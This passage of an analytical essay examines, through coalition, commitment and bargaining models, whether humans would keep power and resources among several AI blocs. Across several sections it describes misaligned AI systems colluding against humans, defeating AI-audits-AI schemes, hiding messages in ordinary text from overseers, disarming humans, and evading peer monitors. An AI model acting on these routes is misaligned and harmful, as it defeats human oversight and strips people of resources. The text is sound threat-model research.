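The results for three and four blocs follow a general pattern. When there is an odd number of equal blocs, each stronger than humans, a majority of the blocs always wins, whichever side humans take. With five blocs, for example, any three outweigh the other two plus humans, because the third bloc is stronger than humans. The same reasoning applies to any odd number of blocs, so humans are dispensable.

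An even number of equal blocs can split into two equal halves, and humans then decide the winner however weak they are. With four blocs, humans have a value of 1/5 whether their strength is 4 or 0.001.

We should therefore be suspicious of the even case, where humans matter only because the blocs are perfectly matched. Once the blocs differ, humans can decide a contest between two groups of blocs only if the gap between the groups is smaller than the humans' strength. With two blocs and humans at 10, the blocs could stand at 49 and 41 and humans would still have a value of 1/3, but at 51 and 39 the stronger bloc would win alone. With humans at 0.001, almost any difference between the blocs would make humans dispensable.

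A change in the number of blocs can have the same effect. If one of the four blocs of 24 collapsed, three equal blocs would remain and the humans' value would drop from 1/5 to 0, even though humans would be no weaker. The Haudenosaunee scouts were likewise no weaker when France was beaten.

### Coalitions that survive their own victory

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models political regimes in which no institution can enforce promises, so members of a coalition cannot commit to not expelling each other after winning power. In the model, a coalition lasts only if no group within it is both strong enough to expel the rest and able to last afterwards.

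Under majority rule, the stronger of two unequal parties expels the weaker, but three parties all survive if none is stronger than the other two combined. Any two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would then be left alone with a stronger party and be expelled next. It foresees this and refuses to attack, so the third party is safe.

This is a more hopeful mechanism for humans than tipping the balance, because it can protect a party that the others could easily defeat. Whether it does depends on the numbers. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that four axioms pick out a single ruling coalition, provided no two coalitions have exactly the same strength:

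- Inclusion: the ruling coalition exists and contains only parties from the original group.
- Power: it is strong enough to win, which under majority rule means more than half of the total strength.
- Self-enforcement: it would last if it ruled.
- Rationality: if several coalitions meet these conditions, the one with the least total strength rules, because its members get larger shares.

Suppose three AI blocs have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and humans have 1.5. The total is 13.5, so a coalition needs more than 6.75. No party has that much alone. Some pairs do, but pairs don't last. All four trios are strong enough, but the trio of humans, 3 and 5 would not last, because 5 is more than the other two have together. The other three would last: humans with 3 and 4 (8.5 in total), humans with 4 and 5 (10.5), and the three blocs together (12). By the rationality axiom, humans, 3 and 4 rule and expel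 the strongest bloc. Without humans, the three blocs would have stayed together.

If humans have only 0.5, the total is 12.5 and a coalition needs more than 6.25. Humans and the blocs with 3 and 4 are still strong enough together, but their trio would no longer last, because the bloc with 4 is stronger than the other two members combined, who have 3.5. The other two trios that include humans fail for the same reason. The only lasting trio is the three blocs, which excludes humans.

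Leaving aside exact ties, humans belong to the ruling coalition if their strength is between 1 and 5. The lower limit is the gap in strength between one bloc and the next. If humans had between 5 and 12, the three blocs would be the weakest lasting coalition and would expel humans for being too strong. The paper gives the same example with a fourth party of strength 10. Above 12, humans can rule alone. In this model, humans who strengthened themselves to be safe could end up uniting the blocs against them.

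In the model, adding weak enough parties to any set of blocs without exact ties does not change who rules, and the new parties stay outside the ruling coalition. The Shapley value leads to the same conclusion, because humans who are weak enough are never pivotal when no two groups of blocs are exactly tied.

Under majority rule, a lasting coalition no longer lasts if it gains or loses any single member. In the coalition of humans, 3 and 4, if the bloc of 3 broke down, humans would be left alone with the bloc of 4, which would expel them. The bloc of 4 would also expel them if it grew by more than an eighth, because it would then outweigh its two partners combined.

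Raising the majority needed for an expulsion does not reliably protect members either, because it can make some expulsions safer for those who carry them out. Three blocs with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 all survive under majority rule. But if an expulsion requires 58 per cent of total strength, the blocs of 3 and 4 can expel the bloc of 5, since together they have just over 58 per cent. The bloc of 3 can join safely because its partner would then have only 57 per cent of the remaining strength, which is enough to expel it under majority rule but not under the higher threshold.

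Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with Stalin's Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest ruling body. Only 12 of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952 survived through 1952, and some purges followed the death of a prominent member, as the result about removing members would suggest. However, Acemoglu and colleagues invented the strengths they assign to Politburo members, so these episodes don't test the mechanism.

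The outcome also depends on how certain the stronger side is to win. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that it always wins. In *Power Consolidation*, Polborn and Polborn (2025) instead assume that an attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability *a*^α / (*a*^α + *d*^α), so the stronger side wins more reliably when α is higher. They find that most three-party balances are then unstable, especially those between near-equals.

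The coalition of humans, 3 and 4 shows why. In peace, the bloc of 3 has 3/8.5, or about 35.3 per cent, of the benefits. If it helped the bloc of 4 to remove humans, it would then have to fight that bloc. When α is 2, it can expect 34.4 per cent from doing this, so it refuses. When α is 1.5, it has a better chance of winning the second fight and can expect 35.8 per cent, so it joins the attack. Humans are safe here only while the weaker bloc's chance of winning that fight is too low to make the attack worthwhile. AI blocs might find the outcome of a war between them very hard to predict, which would be bad for humans if this model is right.

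### When attackers cannot control their allies' gains

Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reaches a more favourable result for victims by modelling what happens during an attack. Suppose two states attack a third, which resists one of them while the other takes its resources unopposed. The attacker that meets resistance does better to change sides and help the victim, because an ally that grows too strong will be a danger to it. Wagner concludes that victims keep their independence partly because states cannot stop their allies from taking advantage of the division of the victims' resources.

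If two AI blocs each held 40 and humans held 20, a bloc that took more than 10 from humans would have over half of the total. The other bloc would have to turn against it while humans still had something left. Wagner's notes also discuss a way for the victim to protect itself, by quickly giving the unopposed attacker just enough to reach half of the total. Here humans would hand over 10 and keep 10. This works only if the other attacker cannot make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete.

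In Wagner's game, how much the victim keeps depends on how fast an attacker can absorb resources compared with how fast the others can redirect theirs. Colonial powers needed years to turn conquered land into military strength. An AI bloc might start running copies of itself on seized computers within hours, and its rival might not react in time.

Three blocs with 30 each would be worse for humans with 10 because, as in the first example of three blocs, no bloc could outweigh the other two by taking everything humans had. The victim also loses its protection if the attackers can arrange to grow equally, as the powers that divided Poland tried to do. Wagner notes that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make an international system less stable. Whether AI systems could bind themselves in this way is a question for theories of agreement.

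### Surviving and keeping one's resources

A party can survive under a balance of power and still lose most of what it has. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, distinguish a system in which no state is in danger of being eliminated from one in which no state is in danger of losing resources. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls these system stability and resource stability. Resource stability guarantees system stability, since a state that cannot lose resources cannot be eliminated, but a system can be stable while its members lose resources.

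In Niou and Ordeshook's theory, a state's survival depends on whether it is essential, meaning that at least one winning coalition would lose if it left. Humans with 10 percent of total power would be essential alongside two blocs with 45 percent each, but not alongside three blocs with 30 percent each. Being essential is more likely to protect a party's existence than its property, so humans might keep enough strength to be useful to a bloc as an ally while the blocs took the rest.

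*Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) later presented a game in which nobody can enforce agreements, and found conditions under which a balance keeps every state sovereign. It compares this world to the frictionless planes of physics. As Polborn and Polborn describe the game, stability requires one party to control exactly half of all resources, so that neither that party nor the others combined can overpower the other side. Real blocs would be unlikely to keep such an exact split for long.

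Horowitz's *The Balance of Power* (2001) has the most encouraging result for dispensable parties. It compares two assumptions about deterrence. The first is that every threatened country must be able to serve as a crucial partner in deterring any threat. Under this assumption, the balance guarantees the resources of all members of minimum winning coalitions. The second, which Horowitz considers weaker and more traditional, is that some coalition must be available to deter any threat. The guarantee then extends to countries outside the minimum winning coalitions, so humans could be safe even if no winning coalition needed them.

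But that assumption includes most of what a defender of the AI balance needs to prove, namely that the other blocs would deter an attack on humans. It also doesn't help if all the blocs attack together, because no coalition is left to deter them. The result is still useful because it shows that self-interested states could protect a dispensable party. Blocs might have reason to defend humans if they expected an unpunished seizure to be followed by others.

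Horowitz also lists conditions that can make the mechanism fail, including economic growth, technology that favours the attacker, uncertainty among leaders who like taking risks, and alliances that cannot easily change. Rapid AI progress would probably bring growth and uncertainty, and might well favour attackers.

### What the models leave out

The examples above assume that strengths add, so that a bloc of 30 and humans at 10 always make 40. Real strengths may not combine this way. Suppose humans run the power stations that supply all three blocs of 30, and can halve the strength of any bloc they oppose. One bloc allied with humans would then have 40 against the other two blocs' combined 30, and would win. Humans could be left out on the original numbers, but their control of the power supply makes them worth having as an ally, even though nobody's nominal strength has changed. How long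 humans could keep this advantage depends on what AI systems still need from them, a question that bargaining models address.

Humans may also add less strength to a coalition than their combined strength suggests, because they are not a single party. If they split evenly between two equal blocs, neither bloc would gain an advantage over the other.

The models also mostly assume that shares change only when one party takes from another. Suppose two blocs of 45 each double in strength every year while humans stay at 10. At first humans can decide the contest as long as the gap between the blocs is under 10, or about 22 per cent of a bloc's strength. After five years each bloc has 1,440, and a gap of 0.7 per cent makes humans dispensable. A party that grows more slowly than the others can therefore stay decisive only if the others are ever more evenly matched. The blocs could also foresee this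 and postpone any offer to humans until they no longer needed to make one.

Finally, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every party cares only about its own share of power, and that a party left out of the ruling coalition doesn't care who is in it. The model therefore treats humans living comfortably on protected property the same as humans who have lost everything. It also cannot represent AI blocs that disagree about how to treat humans, and that disagreement might matter more than anything else in these examples.

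A bloc that wanted to protect humans would help most if it had few rivals. Suppose humans hold 10 of 100 units of power. If two blocs hold 45 each, humans and one friendly bloc have 55 and can defeat the other. If three blocs hold 30 each, humans and one friendly bloc have only 40, and the other two, with 60, can overrule them if the two agree. Humans would then need a second bloc that was friendly, or at least unwilling to help attack them.

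## Arguments from theory: whether the agreements and laws of AI systems would include humans

In some coalition models, humans are safe only because a bloc that helped another rob them could be its partner's next victim. Advanced AI systems might be able to remove that risk by making promises to each other that they cannot break. Humans could then be much worse off, unless they were parties to those promises or the systems still followed a law that covered humans.

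### Why humans might be left out

Rivals keep an agreement only if each has good reason to expect the other to keep it. People can't observe one another's intentions directly, so they rely on courts, contracts and reputations for this. But an AI system is a program, and a capable enough system might read a rival's program, or predict its behaviour, well enough to know whether the rival would keep an agreement. Humans could not check a superintelligence this way, and it could not read a human brain as it would a program. Reliable agreements would therefore form only among the AI systems, which could then divide humans' property among themselves.

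Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity, and thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

He also expects attempts to set AI systems against each other to fail. In his example, one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker secretly wants to make paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve them. Schemes like Karnofsky's, in which some AI systems audit others, would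 fail in the same way.

Verification between AI systems stops humans from breaking up a plot by paying one system to inform on another. Suppose two AI systems could seize human assets worth 20 and split them equally. Humans offer 12 to a system that exposes the other's plot, and the exposed system loses 10. If both inform, neither gains anything. Each system then does better by informing, whatever the other does, because it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other goes through with the plot, and 0 instead of -10 if the other informs. But if each can verify that the other will join exactly when it does, the only possible outcomes are 10 for both or 0 for both, so both join.

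The example leaves out how the plot begins, and a system that receives an offer could show it to the humans and collect the reward. One answer is that superintelligences might not need to send offers. If all good reasoners arrive at similar methods, each system could work out what the others would do from its own decision, much as a person might predict what an identical copy of themselves would do. This is the most speculative step in the argument. Two systems that reason alike could still disagree about how to split the assets, and each might hide how it reasons to get a larger share.

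### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the managers and staff of the new company may not do what its owners want. Dai suggests that merging could be much more attractive for AI systems, which could build a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

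If one AI system wants A and another wants B, they might agree to build a new system that maximises 0.6A + 0.4B, with the weights reflecting their relative strength. Human goals would have a weight of zero unless somebody in the negotiation insisted on including them. Humans couldn't easily insist, because nobody yet knows how to specify human values precisely in a program or check that a program has them.

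Two AI systems would not need to trust each other much to replace themselves with a single new system. They could agree on its design, build it where both could watch, and gradually move their resources to it before shutting themselves down.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai also points out a disadvantage of keeping AI systems under human control. A system that humans can shut down or modify seemingly can't merge with one that does not accept such control. The systems that are safest for humans might therefore miss out on agreements that make their rivals stronger, and their owners might be tempted to give up control to keep up.

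### An argument that doesn't depend on reading code

There is also a common-sense argument that misaligned AI systems (those whose goals conflict with what humans want) would ally against humans even if they could not read each other's code or merge. Powerful parties who hate each other often combine to exploit weaker ones, as rival oligarchs and colonial powers have done, because they can talk to each other faster and more often than the weak can talk to them.

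A tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonize might secretly offer to help one of them, and the offer might be worth taking. But the two nations would meet many times before either met the tribe again. The nation with the offer could hint at it to win a concession, which would make its rival suspicious and the tribe's help less valuable. The rival could then make a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations would divide the land, even if they disliked each other.

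However, a party can survive being left out of negotiations. Britain and France excluded Siam from their talks in 1896, but Siam still had something to bargain with.

This version of the argument also suggests that humans could slow or monitor the negotiations as long as they control the channels through which AI systems communicate. Capable systems might get around this by hiding messages in ordinary text, for example in slightly odd phrasing that only another such system would notice.

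### Two fictional deals

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading American and Chinese AI systems are both misaligned, with somewhat different goals. They secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, which gives both systems a larger role in factories and armies. In 2029 they propose a peace agreement under which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments expect Consensus-1 to help both countries flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the two systems' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

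In the scenario, neither side could easily cheat during the replacement. If one side broke the deal when the work was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already ran the new system, as well as all of its rival's machines.

A 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, ends better for some people because one American system is aligned. Its two misaligned rivals estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, so they offer a deal in which they leave Earth alone and together take 75 per cent of space, while the aligned system manages the other 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. The rivals get more than their strength would justify, partly because the aligned system is more averse to the deaths a war would cause. The rivals do not tell the governments that rely on them about the division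 of space, and China's government and other authoritarian regimes later fall.

These stories are not evidence that AI systems would make such deals, because their writers chose what happens. The follow-up's author also tried an ending in which the treaty protected the interests of many nations, but ran into problems and isn't sure whether they reflect reality or a lack of imagination. The difference between the two endings still matters for real proposals, because humans get a share only when a system that serves them takes part in the negotiation, and most of that share goes to the people that system serves.

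### Could rivals really read one another?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI systems with different owners would be transparent to each other. A company can use every available tool to find out what its own system is planning, but a rival's system would not normally have that access. Kulveit adds that methods for building trust between AI systems would mostly also help their overseers. If the systems plot by email, an overseer can read their mailboxes, or pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan.

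The code-reading argument for exclusion works only if AI systems can read each other's goals in their programs but humans can't, even with good tools. If humans could read them too, a system's owners should be able to find dangerous goals early, and if the AI systems couldn't, they would be unable to verify each other's promises. This difference in ability seems plausible once AI systems are far more capable than people, because the best tools for reading an AI might then be other AI systems, which humans would have to trust. It seems less likely for systems at about the human level.

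Kulveit doesn't conclude that humans would be safe. If the oversight worked, AI systems would serve companies and states, and nobody yet knows how to make these institutions serve people in general.

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, expects something between Yudkowsky's view and the hope that AI systems will check each other as the branches of a government do. He thinks AI systems will cooperate with each other more than with humans, but will take an unpredictable amount of time to act as anything like a single agent. One reason is that evolution strongly selected humans for the ability to understand each other, and developers will probably put less emphasis on that skill in AI systems. The systems' goals may also not be explicit formulas that they could combine, and a system might lie about which program it was running. In the meantime, humans might have enough bargaining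 power to get some of their values into whatever the systems agree on.

McCluskey compares humans' position with that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and take them to the vet, but people also cooperate to have cats neutered, and cats can't influence that decision. He also warns that AI systems could respect checks and balances with each other while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. AI systems could therefore exclude humans without uniting, as long as they agreed on how to treat humans.

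The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed ways to make it harder for AI systems to collude. Developers would have several different systems compete to propose solutions and have other systems criticise the proposals. They would also give each system only the information its task requires and not let it remember earlier tasks. McCluskey gives these ideas a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. He thinks developers could manage the added burden, but that a typical developer wouldn't accept it without widespread concern about collusion.

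### Law as a promise to defend the victim

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, at first doubted Hanson's claim that law could protect humans from far more capable machines, then partly changed her mind. She describes law as a promise that a very large group makes in advance to side with whoever is attacked. The strongest coalition could otherwise take what it wants, but under law a coalition that robs a weak party has to face a much stronger group. This protection doesn't depend on anyone needing the victim's help, so law could protect humans even if they were dispensable in the coalition models.

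The obvious danger is that most of the group could band together to rob the weak. Grace gives two reasons why this is difficult, and neither depends on human nature.

Organising a plot against humans is risky. Anyone who recruits others to break the law can expect punishment if one of them reports it, and those approached also risk punishment if they stay silent. Suppose a plot needs 51 of 100 equally strong AI systems, and each of the 50 that the first plotter approaches has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64 per cent. If three equal blocs hold all the power, the plotter needs only one partner, and the chance falls to 2 per cent. Law would therefore protect humans much better in Naam's plural world than in Kokotajlo's world of about ten minds. A bloc that is friendly to humans has more influence when it has few rivals, but those rivals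 can also conspire more easily.

The robbery would also set a precedent, giving members of the majority more reason to expect another robbery, in which any of them might be the victim. Many would therefore rather keep the law than share the proceeds.

Suppose AI systems own 99 per cent of all wealth and humans own 1 per cent. If robbing humans has a 5 per cent chance of causing a breakdown of law that destroys 30 per cent of everything, the expected loss is 1.5 per cent of all wealth. The AI systems would gain only 1 per cent, so the robbery isn't worth the risk. If humans owned 60 per cent, the same risk would not deter the AI systems. Fear of a precedent would therefore protect Hanson's retirees, who own a small share of a very rich world, much better than it would protect humans who still owned most things when AI systems became strong enough to take them.

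Grace admits that compassion, as well as law, may protect people in human societies. Most people would not rob the elderly even if they could get away with it, so the absence of such robberies is weak evidence that law protects them. She thinks that even hated minorities usually fare better under law than without it, but says she hasn't studied this closely.

### The line between humans and machines

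Grace makes an exception for societies with one clear line between the strong and the weak. If everyone can see the line, the strong can expect each other to take the same side without the risk of recruiting allies. They can also treat robbing the weak as a special case. An AI system that helped to rob humans would have little reason to fear being robbed next if no similar line divided the AI systems.

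In the numerical example, a clear line might reduce the chance of a breakdown from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss would then be 0.3 per cent of all wealth, less than the 1 per cent gained, so the robbery would be profitable.

Colonial history suggests that this exception is real, since seizures of land in Africa gave property owners in Europe little reason to fear that their own property would be taken.

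Grace thinks humans would be safer if the line between humans and machines were blurred by a wide range of different machines and human-machine combinations, with trade and friendships between them all. She also thinks separate laws for humans and machines would be a terrible idea. That is hard to reconcile with present law, under which people can own property and AI systems can't. Giving AI systems legal rights would remove one legal distinction, but it would also let them accumulate wealth and power.

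Even a mixed society might separate humans from AI systems without anyone intending it. AI systems could promise not to attack any party that can inspect their programs and has verifiably made the same promise. This rule wouldn't mention humans, but humans could not meet either condition. The ability to make verified agreements, which is central to Yudkowsky's argument, could therefore create the kind of division that Grace fears.

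### Would AI systems protect property for their own sake?

A related argument is that AI systems would respect human property because they want secure property themselves. Very capable systems could become far richer than humans by selling their work, so taking humans' wealth would gain them relatively little and weaken the rules that protect their own. People over 80 are in a similar position to humans today. Most are too weak to defend their savings, but robbing them would make younger people worry about being robbed in old age.

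Newer models would overtake older AI systems, so a system that expects to become obsolete has a reason to support rules that protect owners who can no longer earn or fight. This is a better reason than a general preference for order, because it gives systems that are strong now a stake in how the strong treat the weak. However, an older system might protect itself in other ways, such as merging with its successor or getting its successor to adopt some of its goals, and humans would probably find either much harder.

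The critics' main reply is that AI systems could secure their own property without protecting humans, by writing new rules that covered only themselves. Some people expect gradual progress to prevent this, because AI systems would live under human law at every stage and come to rely on it. But people keep laws they dislike partly because it is hard for everyone to switch at once. If AI systems could coordinate much better than people do, they could negotiate a replacement while still obeying the old law, then switch to it together.

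Existing law could also fail to protect humans without anyone breaking it. Grace notes that it is not hard to steal subtly from a minority under the guise of justice. AI systems that controlled the courts and legislatures could tax human-owned land heavily or make its owners meet standards that only machines could afford. Humans with valid title could then lose their land legally.

### Do stronger commitments help humans or hurt them?

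Wagner concludes that binding agreements can make an international system less stable, which is a reason to expect that such agreements among AI systems would harm humans. In his game, the victim is protected because attackers cannot control each other's gains, and a binding agreement would give them that control. He suggests that the American-Soviet conflict over the division of Germany may be an example of allies who lacked it. In the earlier case, where two AI blocs each have 40 per cent of all power and humans have 20, the blocs could make a binding agreement to take 10 each. They would then have all of the humans' power, and neither would end up with more than half of the total.

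But binding agreements could also prevent wars between AI systems, which might kill many human bystanders. Rivals may fight even when a settlement would leave both better off, because neither can make a binding promise not to demand more once it has grown stronger. Systems that could make such promises would have less reason to fight. Humans might then be less likely to die in a war between AI systems, but more likely to lose out if the systems peacefully divided resources among themselves.

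Commitments would help humans most if the AI systems used them to keep Grace's promise. A system that had verifiably bound itself to defend any victim, including humans, could not later join a plot against them. But a binding promise to divide human property would be just as hard to escape. Better technology for binding commitments makes the content of the first agreements much more important, because nobody could easily correct a bad one.

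Humans might still be able to take part in agreements whose terms they could check themselves. They can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, even though they can't read a superintelligence's intentions. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, the treaty at first depends on physical inspections, which require shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Such measures are expensive and would leave many promises unchecked, but they would give humans better evidence than an AI system's word.

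The timing of an agreement would also matter. If AI systems agreed to give human interests even a small weight while they still needed people, and then built a successor bound to keep that weight, humans could benefit long after they had lost the power to demand it.

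## Bargaining models: what humans can demand as AI systems need them less

How much humans could demand from AI systems depends partly on what each side would have if they failed to agree, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Neither side will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than that, and a side that would do well without a deal can hold out for more.

Suppose humans and an AI bloc can produce 100 units a year together. If bargaining fails, the bloc produces 40 alone and humans produce 20, as they did before AI. These are their disagreement points, and cooperation adds 40 to the total. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If they can divide the output however they like, each side gets half of the added 40, so humans end up with 40 and the bloc with 60.

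Now suppose the bloc can produce 80 alone and, if talks fail, will take the land and power stations humans depend on, leaving them nothing. Cooperation adds only 20, and humans get 10. Nobody has fought, and both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but humans have half of what they had before AI.

### When exchange protects humans

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* models the gap between what humans had before AI and what they would have if bargaining failed. Humans get a share *x* of all resources, and the AI systems, which the model first treats as one party, get the rest. The AI is fully productive only if humans have enough resources to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ of its full level, where θ measures the AI's independence from humans.

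An AI that doesn't care about humans gives them resources only to keep them useful. Let κ be what it could produce with all resources at full productivity. It gets κ(1 − *x*) if it cooperates and gives humans a share *x* of the resources, and κθ if it keeps everything and does without them. It gains from cooperating only if *x* is less than 1 − θ. Because κ cancels out, greater capability does not by itself reduce the share an AI would give humans. It does reduce that share if it also makes the AI more independent, and Mohseni assumes this link without trying to prove it.

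The share of resources humans need to be as well off as they were before AI shrinks as AI makes resources more productive for humans. If resources become ten times as productive, a tenth of them is enough. Provided a tenth also sustains human work and institutions, both sides can gain from a deal as long as independence is below 90 per cent. At 70 per cent independence, the AI would give up to 30 per cent of resources, three times what humans need. At 95 per cent, it would give at most 5 per cent, half of what they need. If human work and institutions required a fifth of resources, the limit would fall to 80 per cent.

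Below the limit, a deal that is good for humans is possible, but they may not get it. Suppose humans need a tenth to be as well off as before, but a twentieth is enough to keep them working. An AI that could dictate terms would offer a twentieth, as long as failed talks would leave humans with even less. In the formula Mohseni uses for computations, humans would then have about 62 per cent of what they had before AI.

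This could happen early. Along one path that Mohseni computes, humans need a third of resources, so the limit is 67 per cent independence. But the AI's bargaining power grows as it becomes more independent, and humans fall below their old level at about 34 per cent. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, a good deal for humans was possible in 62 per cent, but they got one from an uncaring AI in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

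Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail, for example by cutting the power to its data centres. If they can destroy a fraction γ of its potential output, the AI will leave them a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. Even a fully independent AI would leave humans a tenth of its output if it would lose more than that by fighting them. But sabotage that destroys 20 units removes a fifth of an output of 100 and only a fiftieth of an output of 1,000, so the damage humans can do would have to grow as fast as the AI's output to preserve this leverage. An AI that gives humans a share only because of such threats would also be better off if humans couldn't make them, so it has a reason to disarm humans.

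### Competition, suppliers and monitors

A defender of the balance of power might answer that rival blocs would compete for human help. Mohseni models several AIs bidding for humans who can work with only one of them. The winner becomes fully productive, while the losers have only what they can produce alone. Each AI raises its bid until winning is no better than losing, so humans get the whole of 1 − θ. If the AIs are 70 per cent independent, humans get 30 per cent of resources, instead of whatever a single powerful AI would have offered. If the AIs are 95 per cent independent, humans get 5 per cent, however many bidders there are. Rivalry therefore helps humans most while they are still useful, as it helped the Haudenosaunee while both empires wanted scouts.

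The AIs in this model bid only for what humans add to production. A bloc in a close contest with another might offer humans far more than that if their support would decide the outcome, because it would want to avoid defeat. But human support is rarely decisive once humans are much weaker than the blocs.

Humans also compete with each other. Suppose two countries can each supply all the electricity a bloc needs, and a country without the contract is left with 5. If one asks for 20, the other can ask for 19 and still get far more than 5, so the bidding continues down to 5. This happens even if the bloc can't run without electricity, because it needs only one of the two countries. The countries could keep the price up by selling jointly, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

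Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something AI systems cannot get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the essential input, such as computing and its supply chain. This group stays above its pre-AI level until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. When the AI is only 50 per cent independent, everyone else already needs it to care about them a good deal to stay above theirs. The gap comes from his assumptions that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. These assumptions are plausible, though, since ordinary workers are easier to replace than the owners of a chip supply chain.

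The result on misaligned AI systems applies more directly to a multipolar order. Suppose variants of AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a tenth of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing, so misaligned variants spread faster unless somebody penalises them. If monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability 0.8 and take half its resources, the expected penalty is 0.4 of its resources. That is four times the tenth it keeps by giving humans nothing, so misaligned variants die out.

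If the monitors come from the same population, however, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread, because those variants don't report each other. When half the population is misaligned, the chance of detection is 0.4 and the expected penalty is 0.2. At 75 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.1, which equals what a misaligned variant saves, and beyond that point misaligned variants take over. The tipping point is lower if aligned variants are more generous. If they left humans 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would be 25 per cent.

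Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. If AI systems police one another, only humans could be those monitors, and only if they can do the job. For now, companies decide which models to copy and which to retire, and this is a strong sanction if they can tell which are misaligned.

A single friendly bloc might not be enough either. Suppose several AIs care about humans to different degrees, and each can give humans some of its resources. Each would rather another AI gave instead, and gives only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. AIs that give grow more slowly, so those that care less come to hold most of the resources. In the model, one insufficiently aligned AI with some resources is enough to eventually bring the human share down to its pre-AI value or lower.

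### Comparative advantage

Some economists expect humans to stay useful even if AI is better at everything. Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) gives the example of an AI that produces $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, using it for medicine would lose $1,000. The human doctor keeps the job because the computing power is worth more in engineering. This is comparative advantage, where each party does what it is best at relative to its other options.

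The argument works only if something limits the supply of AI without limiting humans. Smith thinks computing power is such a limit, partly because a chip factory's cost has tended to double every four years. Energy is not such a limit, because humans need it too. If AI owners could turn more energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy so far that people could not afford food. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed this condition and called for laws to keep data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need.

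He compares the danger to what happened to horses. They were still good at pulling loads when cars arrived, but the land and effort needed to keep them had more profitable uses. Mohseni also cites the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondrion, a part that supplies energy in most complex cells, after acquiring another way to do the one job it still needed the mitochondrion for.

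Having a comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as people want or wages above subsistence. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly argues that workers could keep an advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. In the bargaining model, comparative advantage means only that independence is below 100 per cent. Humans are protected if what they add is worth more than the share they need, and if the AI can't get the same thing from other humans for less.

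### Wages without leverage

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, models an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Only bottleneck work has to increase for the economy to keep growing. As computing power grows, AI systems take on every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

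It would soon be profitable to use AI even in bottleneck work where humans have a comparative advantage, because human labour is limited and relying on it there would hold back the rest of the economy. Restrepo notes that the classic theory of trade never required both countries to specialise. A large enough country produces both goods and sets their relative price.

A worker's wage then depends on how much computing power it would take to replace them. Smith expects the value of AI's best uses to keep rising as society gets richer, which would raise human wages too. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power becomes constant, so wages stop rising while total output keeps growing. Wages stay positive, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

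The same arithmetic explains why people could earn good wages but have almost no leverage. Suppose human work is worth 10 units of computing power and machines supply 90. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by a tenth. If machines grew to supply 990 units, output would fall by only a hundredth, even though nobody's wage had dropped. This lost share of output is 1 − θ in the bargaining model. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

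Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Otherwise, workers could set up a "no-AGI zone", produce as they used to and earn their old wages. The argument fails if they also need something scarce, such as land or energy, because they would have to compete with the AI economy for it. He thinks this would do limited damage, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

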